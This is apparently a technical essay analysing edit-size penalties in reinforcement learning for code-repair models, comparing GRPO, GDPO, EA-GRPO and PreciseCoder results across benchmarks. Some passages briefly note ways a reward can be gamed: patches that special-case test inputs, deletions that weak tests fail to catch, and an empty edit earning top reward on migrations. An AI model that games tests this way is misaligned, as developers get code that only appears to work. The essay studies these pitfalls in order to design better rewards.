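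However, separate standardisation can partly undo a gate. In the group of ten, the failed answer has the lowest penalty, 0, so its standardised size score is the best in the group at +1.57. Giving passing repairs a bonus of 1 − P and failures no bonus fixes this, because the failure's size score becomes the worst, at −1.57. Under ordinary GRPO, choosing between a gated penalty and a gated bonus only changes how much a pass is worth relative to edit size.

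Liu and colleagues used a bonus of this kind for short, correct answers. On the AIME mathematics benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% when trained with GDPO and 53.3% with GRPO, and 12.3% of its answers were overlong with GDPO, compared with 29.2% with GRPO. On four programming benchmarks, GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases than GRPO, with little change in overlong answers. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, though GDPO still produced fewer overlong answers and fewer errors.

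The weight is an imprecise control under GDPO too. Without the gate, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by no more than 1.3 points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

A simpler way to keep β from canceling is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In an all-pass group, the advantage of a repair with penalty P is then β × (mean penalty − P), so a β of 0.25 makes the advantage five times as large as a β of 0.05 does. A passing repair can still get a negative advantage, because the standard deviation is positive and removing the division doesn't change the sign.

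Liu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools. Accuracy was about the same as with GRPO, but the share of correctly formatted answers was 0%, compared with 76.3% for GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format reward may have been too small to affect training. A very small edit penalty could have the same problem.

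### How much weight keeps passes above failures?

Separate standardisation makes it possible to calculate how much weight edit size can have before a failure might outrank a pass. Zhan and colleagues give the test result a weight of 1 − λ and the edit score a weight of λ. Their proof compares the smallest possible gap in the test result with the largest possible gap in the edit score:

1. If a share p of the group passes, the standardised test result is √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.
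2. The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)). It is smallest when half the group passes, where it equals 2.
3. In a group of G answers, the squares of the standardised edit scores add up to G. Two scores are furthest apart when one is √(G/2), the other is −√(G/2) and the rest are 0, which makes the gap √(2G).
4. A pass therefore always outranks a failure if 2(1 − λ) > λ√(2G), or

λ < 2 / (2 + √(2G)).

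| Group size | Limit on λ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.15 |

Zhan and colleagues used a λ of 1/3 with groups of six, which is just within the limit. The same λ would be exactly at the limit with groups of eight and would exceed it with groups of 16.

In the worst case, a penalty on raw edit size scores a failing empty edit above a passing repair. Suppose three of six answers pass. One failing answer changes nothing, one passing answer changes ten lines, and the other four change five lines each. At λ = 1/3, the ten-line repair has a combined score of +0.09 and the empty edit −0.09. At λ = 0.4, the repair has −0.09 and the empty edit +0.09. The edit score that Zhan and colleagues use makes this less likely, because an empty edit repairs no faults and so earns no credit.

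Their reward for programs that were already correct gave equal weight to the test result and raw edit size. Equal weighting is above the limit for groups of six, but on those programs both terms favour unchanged code.

Even within the limit, a passing repair can get a negative advantage. If five of six answers pass and λ is 1/3, the test result adds only 0.30 to each passing repair's advantage. A passing repair whose size is more than 0.9 standard deviations above the group's average then has a negative advantage. It still ranks above the failure, but training makes it less likely.

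### How many groups teach nothing?

No choice of weight helps when every answer in a group earns the same reward. To see how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues took the repairs sampled during one of their training runs, in groups of six, and scored them again under three rewards:

| Type of group | Share of groups | Tests only | EA-GRPO | Tests and edit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 51% | no signal | signal in 34% of them | signal in 33% of them |
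| Some pass | 35% | signal | signal | signal |
| All fail | 14% | no signal | no signal | signal in about two thirds of them |
| Groups without signal | | 65% | 48% | 39% |

The edit score's advantage over EA-GRPO comes from the groups in which every answer fails, because it gives partial credit for each fault repaired.

Most of the remaining cases with no signal are unavoidable. In 33% of all groups, all six answers were the same passing fix, so there was nothing to compare. Excluding those, 6% of groups had different answers or failures but no signal under the edit score, compared with 15% under EA-GRPO.

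These repairs came from a model that was already learning to make small edits to programs with single-line bugs. A model trained only to pass tests would probably produce more varied repairs, giving EA-GRPO more differences to rank. In about a third of the groups that gave EA-GRPO a signal, every repair passed the tests, so changing β would have made no difference.

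## Does asking for smaller edits lower the pass rate?

Published results are mixed on whether an edit penalty lowers the pass rate. When Zhu and colleagues added one to the test reward, their model's pass rate rose by 4.7 points. Ke and colleagues saw gains with EA-GRPO in three of four settings. Zhan and colleagues then reran EA-GRPO on different bugs and measured losses at two of three model sizes. They argue that developers should expect some loss, because the length of an edit is nearly unrelated to whether it works.

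### What a weak correlation can show

Before any training, Zhan and colleagues sampled 16 repairs per task from the 4B and 9B Qwen models. They calculated the correlation between passing the tests and having few edited lines within each task, then averaged it over the tasks. The average was 0.13 for the 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model. They conclude that training directly on edit size can destabilise learning and lower the pass rate.

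Both correlations are positive, though, so shorter repairs passed slightly more often. On a task where half the samples pass, a correlation of 0.13 means that an edit one standard deviation shorter than average is about 6.5 percentage points more likely to pass. Taken at face value, this result suggests that favouring this model's shorter repairs would gain a few passes.

Training changes the mix of answers, however, and the correlation describes only the mix before training. Suppose a model's repairs for some task look like this:

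| Edit | Share of samples | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No lines | 10% | 0% |
| One line | 30% | 60% |
| Ten lines | 60% | 30% |

These invented figures give an overall pass rate of 36% and a correlation of 0.13, close to the untrained 4B model's. If training replaced every ten-line answer with a one-line answer that passed as often as the existing one-line answers, the pass rate would rise to 54%. If it replaced every answer with an empty edit, the pass rate would fall to zero. Both cases start with the same correlation, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

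It also has little bearing on a gated penalty, because the correlation compares passing answers with failing ones, whereas EA-GRPO compares sizes only among passing answers. The argument is stronger against an ungated penalty. Edit size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in passing (0.13² is about 0.017), so such a penalty would mostly reward something unrelated to correctness.

The correlation reverses when whole systems are compared. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. Successful patches from the twelve systems that solved the most issues were on average 223% larger than the developers' own, compared with 118% larger for the bottom twelve. Systems that revise a patch repeatedly also wrote longer patches, so the extra length may be a by-product of methods that solve more issues. Neither correlation can replace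 a comparison of training runs with and without the penalty.

### EA-GRPO on programs with single-line bugs

Zhan and colleagues ran that comparison on programs from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. Language models had inserted one to four faulty lines into each program, at least three lines apart. The training set had 5,274 programs and the test set had 1,205, and the two sets shared no programming problems. For EA-GRPO, they used the settings that had worked best for Ke and colleagues, a group gate of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.05, but sampled six repairs per task instead of eight. They asked for minimal edits in the prompt for every run, including runs that rewarded only passing the tests.

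| Model | Pass rate, tests only → EA-GRPO | Mean edited lines | Edit precision | Faults repaired (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.1% → 53.3% | 13.8 → 3.7 | 30.0% → 58.6% | 60.1% → 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.9% → 59.3% | 11.9 → 3.5 | 41.7% → 67.0% | 68.4% → 76.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.3% → 77.3% | 7.9 → 2.7 | 43.2% → 77.0% | 71.0% → 85.2% |

The penalty cut edits by at least two thirds at every model size. Its effect on the pass rate is much less clear, because Zhan and colleagues give no spread for either method, and each figure appears to come from a single training run. They ran their own method three times each at 4B and 9B, and its pass rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 points at 4B and 1.9 at 9B. Another reward, also repeated at 4B, varied by 1.8 points.

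If test-only training and EA-GRPO vary as much, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 to 2.5 points at 4B and 2.7 at 9B. The 4B loss is 22 tasks and the 27B gain is 12, and chance could explain either. The 9B loss of 55 tasks is more likely to be real, but one run of each method isn't enough to establish that. The benchmark's tests also have an estimated false-positive rate of 1.85%, about the size of the 4B loss.

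Zhan and colleagues also tested RECAP, a method from Luo and colleagues in which a second model trims a finished repair. At 4B, RECAP passed 38.1% of the tasks, 17 points below test-only training. But the repairs it trimmed came from the untrained 4B model, which passes only 36.5%. Trimming those repairs raised the pass rate by 1.6 points and cut the mean edit from 15.3 lines to 2.9. At 9B, trimming raised the pass rate by 6.4 points. The gap between RECAP and test-only training therefore reflects RECAP's weaker starting point and doesn't show that shorter edits lower the pass rate.

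Luo and colleagues trimmed the patches written by a coding agent called SWE-agent. This cut the average patch from 691% larger than the developers' patches to 25% larger, and the agent solved 24 more of the 500 issues in the tests.

A clearer loss appears on the 1,512 correct programs that Zhan and colleagues asked the models to fix. The 27B model trained with EA-GRPO broke 16.6% of them, compared with 12.6% for the test-only model, even though it returned more of them unchanged (44.4% compared with 26.9%). The 4-point difference in broken programs is about three times its sampling error, although it too comes from one run of each method. The 4B and 9B models trained with EA-GRPO also broke slightly more programs than their test-only counterparts.

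The 27B EA-GRPO model broke 30% of the correct programs it edited, compared with 17% for the test-only model. This is possibly because a long rewrite of a working function often still works, while a one-line "repair" of a nonexistent fault usually changes what the function does. The programs it still edited may also have been the most confusing ones.

### Crediting an edit for the faults it repairs

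Zhan and colleagues propose a reward that checks which edited lines were useful, in place of one that counts them. Their method, PreciseCoder, works on programs whose faults and reference repairs are known:

1. Run the tests on the model's program to get the test result T.
2. Match each block of edited lines to the nearest known fault.
3. For each fault, start from the reference solution and replace the reference repair of that fault with the model's block. If the tests pass, the model has repaired the fault.
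4. Calculate recall, the share of faults repaired, and edit precision, which credits only the lines needed for those repairs. If the model's whole program passes, set recall to 1, because no fault can remain even if step 2 matched the blocks badly.
5. Combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low when either one is low.
6. Standardise T and F1 separately within the group, as GDPO does, and add them with weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

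Take a program with two faulty lines, each of which needs a one-line repair:

| Answer | T | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs both faults in two lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes ten lines, including both repairs | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Repairs one fault in one line | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Changes four lines and repairs one fault | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Returns the code unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

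F1 scores a tidy but incomplete repair twice as high as a bulky one that works. The test result therefore has to outweigh F1, and an F1 weight of 1/3 is just small enough to guarantee this in groups of six, by the limit worked out in the previous section.

PreciseCoder's results on the same 1,205 tasks were:

| Model | Pass rate | Difference from tests only | Difference from EA-GRPO | Mean edited lines | Edit precision |
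|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.3% ± 0.9 | +0.2 | +2.0 | 3.0 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.5% ± 1.9 | −1.4 | +3.2 | 3.0 | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (one run) | 79.3% | +3.0 | +2.0 | 2.6 | 79.2% |

The pass rate is about the same as with test-only training, while edits are a quarter to a third as long. PreciseCoder also beat EA-GRPO at every model size. None of those gaps is large compared with the spread between runs, but they all favor PreciseCoder, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The advantage in precision was 6.3 points at 4B, but only 0.7 at 9B and 2.2 at 27B.

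Learning to make small repairs did not visibly harm other programming skills. At both 4B and 9B, PreciseCoder scored above the untrained model on five other coding benchmarks, including two that require writing programs from scratch. It scored higher than test-only training on new LiveCodeBench problems, by 3.5 points at 4B and 5.3 at 9B, but lower on DebugBench, a collection of bugs, by 2.6 and 1.5 points.

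Unlike EA-GRPO, the method needs a reference repair for every training task. Zhan and colleagues suggest using a developer's patch or, if none exists, a model-generated repair that passes the tests. The extra test runs add about 5% to 7% to training time.

### Which parts of the reward cost passes

Zhan and colleagues also trained the 4B model with other combinations of the same ingredients. Those marked ± are averages of three runs:

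| Reward | Pass rate | Edit precision | Mean edited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| ⅔ tests + ⅓ recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| ⅔ tests + ⅓ precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| Tests × precision | 52.6% | 63.1% | 3.3 |
| F1 alone | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| ⅔ tests + ⅓ F1, recall as measured | 52.2% ± 1.8 | 66.1% ± 3.3 | 2.8 ± 0.2 |
| ⅔ tests + ⅓ F1, recall set to 1 for passes (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% ± 0.9 | 64.9% ± 1.3 | 3.0 ± 0.1 |

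Adding recall to the test reward is the most informative change. Recall doesn't penalize unnecessary lines, yet edits shrank from 13.8 lines to 3.8 and the pass rate was the highest in the table. Edits may have shrunk because a block counts toward recall only if it works inside an otherwise correct program, which a piece of a complete rewrite often won't. The 2.1-point rise in the pass rate could be chance, since it comes from a single run, but the drop in edit size is far too large for that. It shows that edits can become much shorter without any length term in the reward and with no sign of a lower pass rate.

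Rewards that include precision shortened edits further, and most of the models trained with them passed fewer tasks. Excluding test-only training, the pass rate generally rises with mean edit length, from 50.0% at 2.5 lines to 57.2% at 3.8. This is the best evidence of a trade-off in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, and it appears only after edits have shrunk by more than two thirds. Some programs contain four faults, so pressure to average fewer than three lines may lead the model to leave one unfixed.

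The ablation also shows that a metric's strong correlation with passing before training doesn't guarantee that training on it will maintain the pass rate. In samples from the untrained models, recall had a correlation of more than 0.71 with passing, and F1 had one of more than 0.62 when recall was set to 1 for passing programs. Zhan and colleagues chose F1 partly for this reason. Some of the correlation is automatic, since a program passes when all its faults are fixed. Training on F1 alone, with recall as measured, still gave the lowest pass rate in the table. It was 3.3 points below EA-GRPO, whose penalty uses edit size, which is only weakly correlated with passing.

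The small adjustment to recall in step 4 seems to matter. Without it, a working program loses credit for actual repairs when its edits don't match the known faults. The adjustment raised the pass rate by 3.1 points, and this difference is better supported than most of the others because both versions had three runs.

### Most of the effect comes from the first sixth

Zhan and colleagues varied the weight on F1 for the 4B model, this time under ordinary GRPO. Raising the weight from 0 to 1/6 nearly doubled precision and lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points. Precision then levelled off, and from 1/6 to 5/6 the pass rate varied no more than it did between repeated runs at a single weight.

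Almost all of the gain in precision and the loss in passes therefore came from raising the weight from 0 to 1/6, and they tested no weights in between. A weight of 1/50 might keep most of the precision and lose fewer passes, or it might behave like 1/6, as the cancellation in all-pass groups would suggest.

The 2.9-point loss also complicates the case against penalties on edit size. It occurred with F1, the score that Zhan and colleagues recommend, and it is larger than the 1.8 points that EA-GRPO lost at the same model size. Their main experiment used GDPO, which standardises the two rewards separately, and showed no loss. Separate standardisation may have protected the pass rate as much as the choice of F1 did. PreciseCoder differs from EA-GRPO in both the score and the standardisation, and Zhan and colleagues report no run that combined GDPO with a plain size penalty on buggy programs.

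### Asking in the prompt

Developers can also ask a model for small edits without training it to make them, and the effect on the pass rate varies even more. In the largest comparison, by Zhu and colleagues, asking models to preserve the original code raised the pass rate in 40 of 50 settings with commercial and other leading models. In a separate group of smaller open models, the average pass rate rose from 78.8% to 82.8%.

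Ke and colleagues found that adding one sentence asking for minimal changes to Verilog repair prompts lowered GPT-4's pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0% but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 56.7% to 68.0%. Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo 3 7B a stricter prompt that listed what to leave alone, such as variable names and control flow. The share of its edits that passed every test rose from 12.4% to 19.3% on code written by Haiku 4.5 but fell from 16.9% to 12.3% on code written by Qwen3.5. The prompt also did not reliably make the edits smaller, so a change in the pass rate after such a request may not be caused by edit size.

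### What could reconcile the training results

There are eight comparisons between training that rewards only passing tests and training that also penalises the size of passing edits. The Qwen2.5-Coder results come from Ke et al., the Qwen3 result from Zhu et al., and the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 results from Zhan et al.

| Model | Test programs | Tests only | With penalty | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
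| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 164 in Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 164 in Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 352 in Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 352 in Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 400 in Python | 73.5% | 78.2% | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1,205 in Python | 55.1% | 53.3% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,205 in Python | 63.9% | 59.3% | −4.6 |
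| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,205 in Python | 76.3% | 77.3% | +1.0 |

The pass rate rose by half a point on average. With so few runs, ordinary variation between them would produce a table much like this one even if the true effect were near zero. There may also be real differences between the settings.

Model size alone does not explain these differences. The 27B model's pass rate rose, but so did a 3B model's on Verilog, and the 9B model's pass rate fell more than the 4B model's.

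The coefficient is also unlikely to be the cause. Ke and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs, as did Zhan and colleagues. At that value, a working repair can get a negative advantage only when all six repairs in its group pass, so any damage would have to come mainly from those groups. Training on them teaches the model to prefer short edits on easy programs, and it may carry that preference over to harder ones. Zhu and colleagues used a much harsher reward and got one of the two largest gains.

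The type of bug is a more plausible explanation. The bugs that Zhu and colleagues used need only tiny fixes. The programs that Zhan and colleagues tested on have up to four faults, and the benchmark's developers deliberately kept those for which short, correct repairs are hard to find. They removed 1,838 of 7,589 programs because at least seven of nine leading models had repaired them correctly with no unnecessary lines.

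On such programs, a model that can't locate the last of four faults can still pass by rewriting the function from the problem description, which the prompt includes. A size penalty discourages rewriting, so a model that depends on it would pass less often.

The 27B results suggest that a strong enough model doesn't depend on rewriting code to pass tests. After test-only training, that model's recall, the share of faults repaired according to the block-by-block check, was 71.0%, but 76.3% of its programs passed. Recall can be lower than the pass rate only if some passing programs contain edits that fail the check, as rewrites often do. EA-GRPO removed most of the excess editing, and the model still passed about as many programs. The 4B and 9B models may have been less able to pass without rewriting. Pass rates by number of faults per program would test this, but Zhan and colleagues don't report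 them for these runs.

Training for smaller edits can also lower the pass rate over several attempts, even when the single-attempt rate changes little. On Python, the 3B model that Ke and colleagues trained with EA-GRPO was only 1.5 points behind test-only training with one attempt per bug. With ten attempts, it solved 81.1% of the bugs, compared with 88.4% after test-only training and 86.5% before any training. The model seems to have settled on a narrower range of repairs, so extra attempts helped it less. In the other three settings, its ten-attempt rate matched or exceeded that of test-only training. The ten-attempt rate is more relevant for a developer who samples several repairs and keeps one that passes.

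## Does the penalty discourage larger changes that a task needs?

A model has to try large changes to learn which ones work. If the penalty lowers the reward for large edits before the model has learned to make them succeed, the model tries them less often and may never get enough practice. This is mainly a problem when a task needs a refactor (a restructuring of existing code) or a feature that touches several files, rather than a one-line bug fix.

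### A one-line patch and a forty-line restructuring

Suppose an online shop's program calculates discounts in five separate places, and the tests require all five to agree. The model can change one line, which passes 10% of the time. Or it can change forty lines to move the calculation into one shared function. At first only 15% of these restructurings pass, but with practice 80% would. With a coefficient λ of 0.01 per changed line, these invented figures give the following expected rewards:

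| Penalty | One-line patch | Restructuring at first | Restructuring after practice | Pass rate the restructuring needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 10% |
| Total size, ungated | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.40 | 49% |
| Total size, gated on passing | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 17% |

Once a model can reliably do the restructuring, this coefficient doesn't discourage it under any of the three rewards. But at the start of training, the restructuring passes only 15% of the time (the 15% column). Under the ungated penalty, it has to pass about half the time before it earns more reward on average than the patch, so until then training does little to encourage it.

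The same thing happens inside a GRPO group. Suppose a group contains four one-line patches, which all fail, and four restructurings, one of which passes. Under the ungated penalty, the working restructuring earns 0.60, each failed restructuring −0.40 and each patch −0.01, so the mean is −0.08. The working restructuring is 0.68 above the mean, but the three failed ones are each 0.32 below it. The restructurings therefore get a net push of −0.28, while the patches get +0.28 even though they all failed.

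With a gate, every failure scores 0 and the mean reward is 0.075, so the restructurings get a net push of +0.30. The gate removes most of the danger in this example because the penalty no longer applies to large attempts that fail.

Training can't do much to encourage restructuring if the model hardly ever produces one. If one answer in 100 is a restructuring and 15% of those pass, only about one group in 42 contains a working one, even with 16 samples per group. This is equally true without a size penalty, when only the tests count. However, a size penalty can make restructurings rarer, because the habit of making smaller edits can carry over from other tasks. When Zhan and colleagues penalised edit size only on programs that were already correct, their 4B model also made much smaller edits to buggy ones.

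### Penalising only the excess over a reference

A designer can try to protect large changes by subtracting the size of a known good edit. If the reference for the discount task is a forty-line restructuring, the model's restructuring has an excess of 0 and bears no penalty. Whether this helps depends on the rest of the reward:

| Penalty on excess over forty lines | One-line patch | Restructuring at first | Pass rate the restructuring needs to win |
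|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 0.49 | 0.15 | 49% |
| Gated on passing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Gated, with no bonus for going below the reference | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10% |

In the ungated version, subtracting the reference changes nothing, because it adds the same 0.40 to every answer's reward and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean. The restructuring still needs to pass 49% of the time.

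With a gate, only passing answers get the extra 0.40, so the subtraction makes a pass worth more on tasks that need large edits. The one-line patch still has an advantage because its excess is −39 lines, so a pass earns 1.39. Zhu and colleagues' reward works this way, although their reference fixes are so short that a repair can't be much shorter. Setting negative excesses to zero removes the bonus and restores the 10% threshold of the test-only reward.

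All of this assumes the reference is large. If a developer found a clever one-line fix for the discounts, the restructuring exceeds it by 39 lines, and the penalty is almost the same as one on total size. A model that can't find that fix is then penalized for using the method it can manage.

### What each baseline assumes

Measuring from the original code needs no reference solution, but it counts every changed line against the repair. EA-GRPO softens this by comparing passing repairs only with one another. If every working answer to the discount task changes about forty lines, none is penalised for changing that many. But if a small, unsound patch also passes, for example by special-casing the test inputs, the sound restructuring gets a higher penalty because it is larger.

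A minimal fix is a fairer baseline when it is known. Even with inserted bugs, the reference fix isn't always the smallest. Across the four training methods that Zhu and colleagues compared, 8.5% of correct repairs to new kinds of fault changed fewer tokens than the reference. A refactor rarely has an inserted fault to reverse, so nobody can identify the minimal change with confidence.

Most real tasks have a human's edit to compare against. Using that edit, as Zhong and colleagues did in *CROCODIL*, assumes that the developer changed about as much as the task required. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu tested something close to this assumption on SWE-bench Verified by reverting each block of code in the developers' patches and rerunning the task's tests. The tests still passed for 33% of the blocks. A stricter check that also compared the program's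 behaviour on extra inputs found only 3% of the blocks unneeded. That figure is low partly because the check treats the behaviour of the developer's code as correct. Still, a reward that used only the tests to decide which code was necessary would penalise about a third of the developers' blocks.

Removing whatever the tests don't require can also break working patches. Goel and colleagues took 2,495 patches by coding agents and removed each block of code that could be deleted without failing the agent's own tests or the repository's existing tests. This deleted about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and about 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. Most of the wrongly deleted code handled cases that neither set of tests covered. They pruned finished patches and did not train a model this way, but a size penalty combined with weak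 tests would reward the same deletions.

The choice of reference matters more when a task has several valid designs. Excess distance compares only sizes, so a different design of the same length is not penalized. A 40-line design measured against a 12-line reference has an excess of 28 lines, however good it is. Zhu and colleagues found that this happens even with small bugs when they audited high-excess repairs.

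PreciseCoder is stricter in one respect, because it checks each block of an edit inside the reference solution. A redesign can pass every test as a whole but fail this check on every block and get an F1 score of 0. It then ranks below a passing repair that follows the reference, but above any edit that fails the tests.

Another option is to check for the intended change without prescribing its size. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 large refactorings from open-source projects. For each one, a language model wrote rules describing code patterns that should disappear and patterns that should replace them. In one task, a project replaces a central helper function with several specialised ones, and two patches that give the new functions different names both satisfy the rule. The researchers also filtered out rules that enforced arbitrary choices, and a human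 expert agreed with 80% of the filter's decisions in a small sample. The paper uses the rules to evaluate agents, but they could also serve as part of a reward.

### Do extra attempts find the larger repairs?

If training makes a model stop sampling some kind of repair, more attempts won't solve the bugs that only this kind of repair fixes. The ten-attempt results from Ke and colleagues are therefore the nearest evidence on exploration. Their fix_2@10 measure counts only passing edits up to twice the size of the reference fix. Subtracting it from the ordinary ten-attempt pass rate gives the share of bugs that ten attempts solve only with larger edits:

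| Model and language | Solved in ten attempts: untrained | Tests only | EA-GRPO | Solved only with larger edits: tests only | EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 86.5% | 88.4% | 81.1% | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| 7B, Python | 93.8% | 91.9% | 93.2% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| 3B, Verilog | 63.6% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 15.3% | 6.2% |
| 7B, Verilog | 72.7% | 72.9% | 72.8% | 44.9% | 0.1% |

The 3B model's results on Python are consistent with the worry that the penalty discourages exploration. After EA-GRPO, the model almost never solved a bug with a large edit alone, and its success rate within ten attempts was lower than the untrained model's. Going from five attempts to ten raised its rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 4.3 points for the untrained model.

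The other three rows show that a model can give up large edits without solving fewer bugs. The 7B model also lost nearly all of its large repairs on Python, but it solved slightly more bugs within ten attempts than the test-only model. It had evidently learned short repairs for the same bugs. The 3B model also learned many short repairs, but not enough to replace the large ones.

One loss in four comparisons, each from a single training run, is too little evidence to establish a general pattern. Every bug in these tests has a short fix, so the results show at most that a weaker model can depend on large edits, not what happens when the task itself requires one.

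### From single-line bugs to repositories

Zhan and colleagues trained only on programs with single-line bugs, then tested the models on 484 tasks with multi-line or repository-level bugs. A model that had learned to change two or three lines whatever the task should do badly here. PreciseCoder instead raised the pass rate by 10 to 13 points over the untrained model at every size:

| Model | Mean edited lines, untrained → PreciseCoder | Change in edit precision | Mean edited lines on single-line bugs |
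|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.8 → 10.8 | +20.3 points | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9 → 12.0 | +16.7 points | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.4 → 6.8 | +20.2 points | 2.6 |

The trained models still adjusted their edits to the task. The 4B model changed 3.6 times as many lines on these bugs as on single-line ones. PreciseCoder also beat EA-GRPO on pass rate and precision at every size. But these results are averages, which would change little even if the few bugs that need the longest repairs had become harder to solve.

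The models also worked as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Issues resolved | Extra changed lines relative to the developer's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.9% | not reported |
| Tests only | 28.1% | 58% |
| EA-GRPO | 27.1% | 37% |
| PreciseCoder | 32.7% | 29% |

The gap between EA-GRPO and test-only training is about five of 500 issues, which could easily be due to chance. PreciseCoder's lead of 4.6 points over test-only training is more encouraging, but the sampling error of that difference is about 3 points. At 27B, PreciseCoder resolved 70.8% of the issues, compared with 69.5% for test-only training and 67.9% for the untrained model. Neither size penalties nor edit scores visibly stopped these models from making the changes the issues required.

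In a different agent, however, which allowed five turns to view and edit a single file, the 9B PreciseCoder model had a pass rate 2.9 points lower than the test-only model, though its precision was higher. When Zhan and colleagues trained a 9B model with the PreciseCoder reward inside this agent, it had the highest pass rate (56.3%) and the highest precision of the 9B models they tested there. The earlier model may therefore have passed fewer tasks because it had not been trained in this agent, and not because the penalty discouraged larger edits.

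Most SWE-bench Verified issues also need only fairly local changes. The developers' patches that Goel and colleagues analysed average 2.8 separate blocks of changed code. Solving such issues requires finding the right place in a large repository, but seldom redesigning the repository.

### Refactors and new features

None of these repair studies tests whether a penalty prevents a necessary refactor. Zhu and colleagues exclude architectural refactoring and feature extension because broad rewrites are intentional in those tasks. Ke and colleagues studied repairs to single functions and left files and whole projects to future work. Zhan and colleagues trained their models on bug repair and also tested them on writing programs from scratch, but none of their tests targets refactoring.

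The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes an earlier reinforcement learning method for refactoring that rewarded a model when its code compiled and contained the requested refactoring. The reward didn't depend on the size of the change, so the method's results aren't evidence of what a size penalty would do.

Benchmarks show that coding agents sometimes change too little. Thillen and colleagues asked agents to carry out 100 refactorings and scored each patch on whether the tests passed and how closely it matched the developers' refactoring. With detailed instructions, the best agent scored 69.6%. When agents received only an area of the code to improve, none reached 8%, and they tended to make "minimal, insufficient changes" unless told to plan first. Choosing the agents' best plan before they wrote any code raised the top score to 20.6%.

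Part of that gap comes from the task, since the shorter instructions averaged 38 characters and allowed many reasonable refactorings. Thillen and colleagues also did not examine the models' training, so a size penalty may have played no part in the gap. But *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) cites a large study that found a related pattern in real projects, where agents' refactorings leaned towards small consistency changes, such as renaming variables, while people made more structural ones. A penalty on total size would push agents further towards small changes.

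New features raise a similar problem. Goel and colleagues also examined patches for DeepSWE, a set of 113 long feature tasks in five programming languages. These patches have about six times as many code blocks as those for SWE-bench Verified. About a fifth of the blocks in both the agents' and the developers' patches were not needed to pass the tests. Models that solved more of these tasks tended to write patches with a smaller share of needed blocks (rank correlation −0.59). On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was only −0.10.

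One possible reason is that a thorough implementation handles more situations than the tests cover, so it solves more tasks but also contains more code that the tests don't need. If so, penalising the extra code could lower the solve rate on features, even though the penalty is harmless on small bugs. The correlation is based on only 17 models, and other differences between them could explain it.

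Large refactors also need a different scale of penalty. One task in *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of real refactorings, requires coordinated changes to 244 files. A coefficient of 0.01 per line would score any passing patch of more than 100 lines below a failed answer that changed nothing. Dividing the penalty by the size of the repository would make it milder, but it would then hardly penalize unnecessary edits in large projects.

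For some refactors, no positive coefficient on total size works unless the reward also checks that the change took place. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to move 20 repositories to a new language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software does. The old code already passes every test, so under T − λs an empty edit earns the maximum reward of 1, while even a flawless migration earns less.

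Of 520 runs, 30 preserved the software's behaviour but did not complete the migration, and 252 completed it but broke something. Only 28 passed the full evaluation. To avoid rewarding untouched code, Hong and colleagues give a score of zero unless a separate audit confirms the migration. *SWE-Refactor* (2026), a benchmark of 1,099 smaller refactorings, likewise requires both passing tests and evidence in the code's structure that the refactoring took place.

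Even when an audit removes the reward for doing nothing, a large penalty can still discourage necessary changes. The smallest language migration in the Hong benchmark requires the agent to replace about 4,400 lines of source code. Even if failures score 0 and the penalty applies only to successful migrations, a coefficient above about 0.0002 per line would make a perfect migration score lower than a failed one. Penalizing only the excess over a completed reference migration would avoid this, provided that the reference is a reasonable size and smaller changes earn no bonus.

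## Can a constraint replace a hand-set coefficient?
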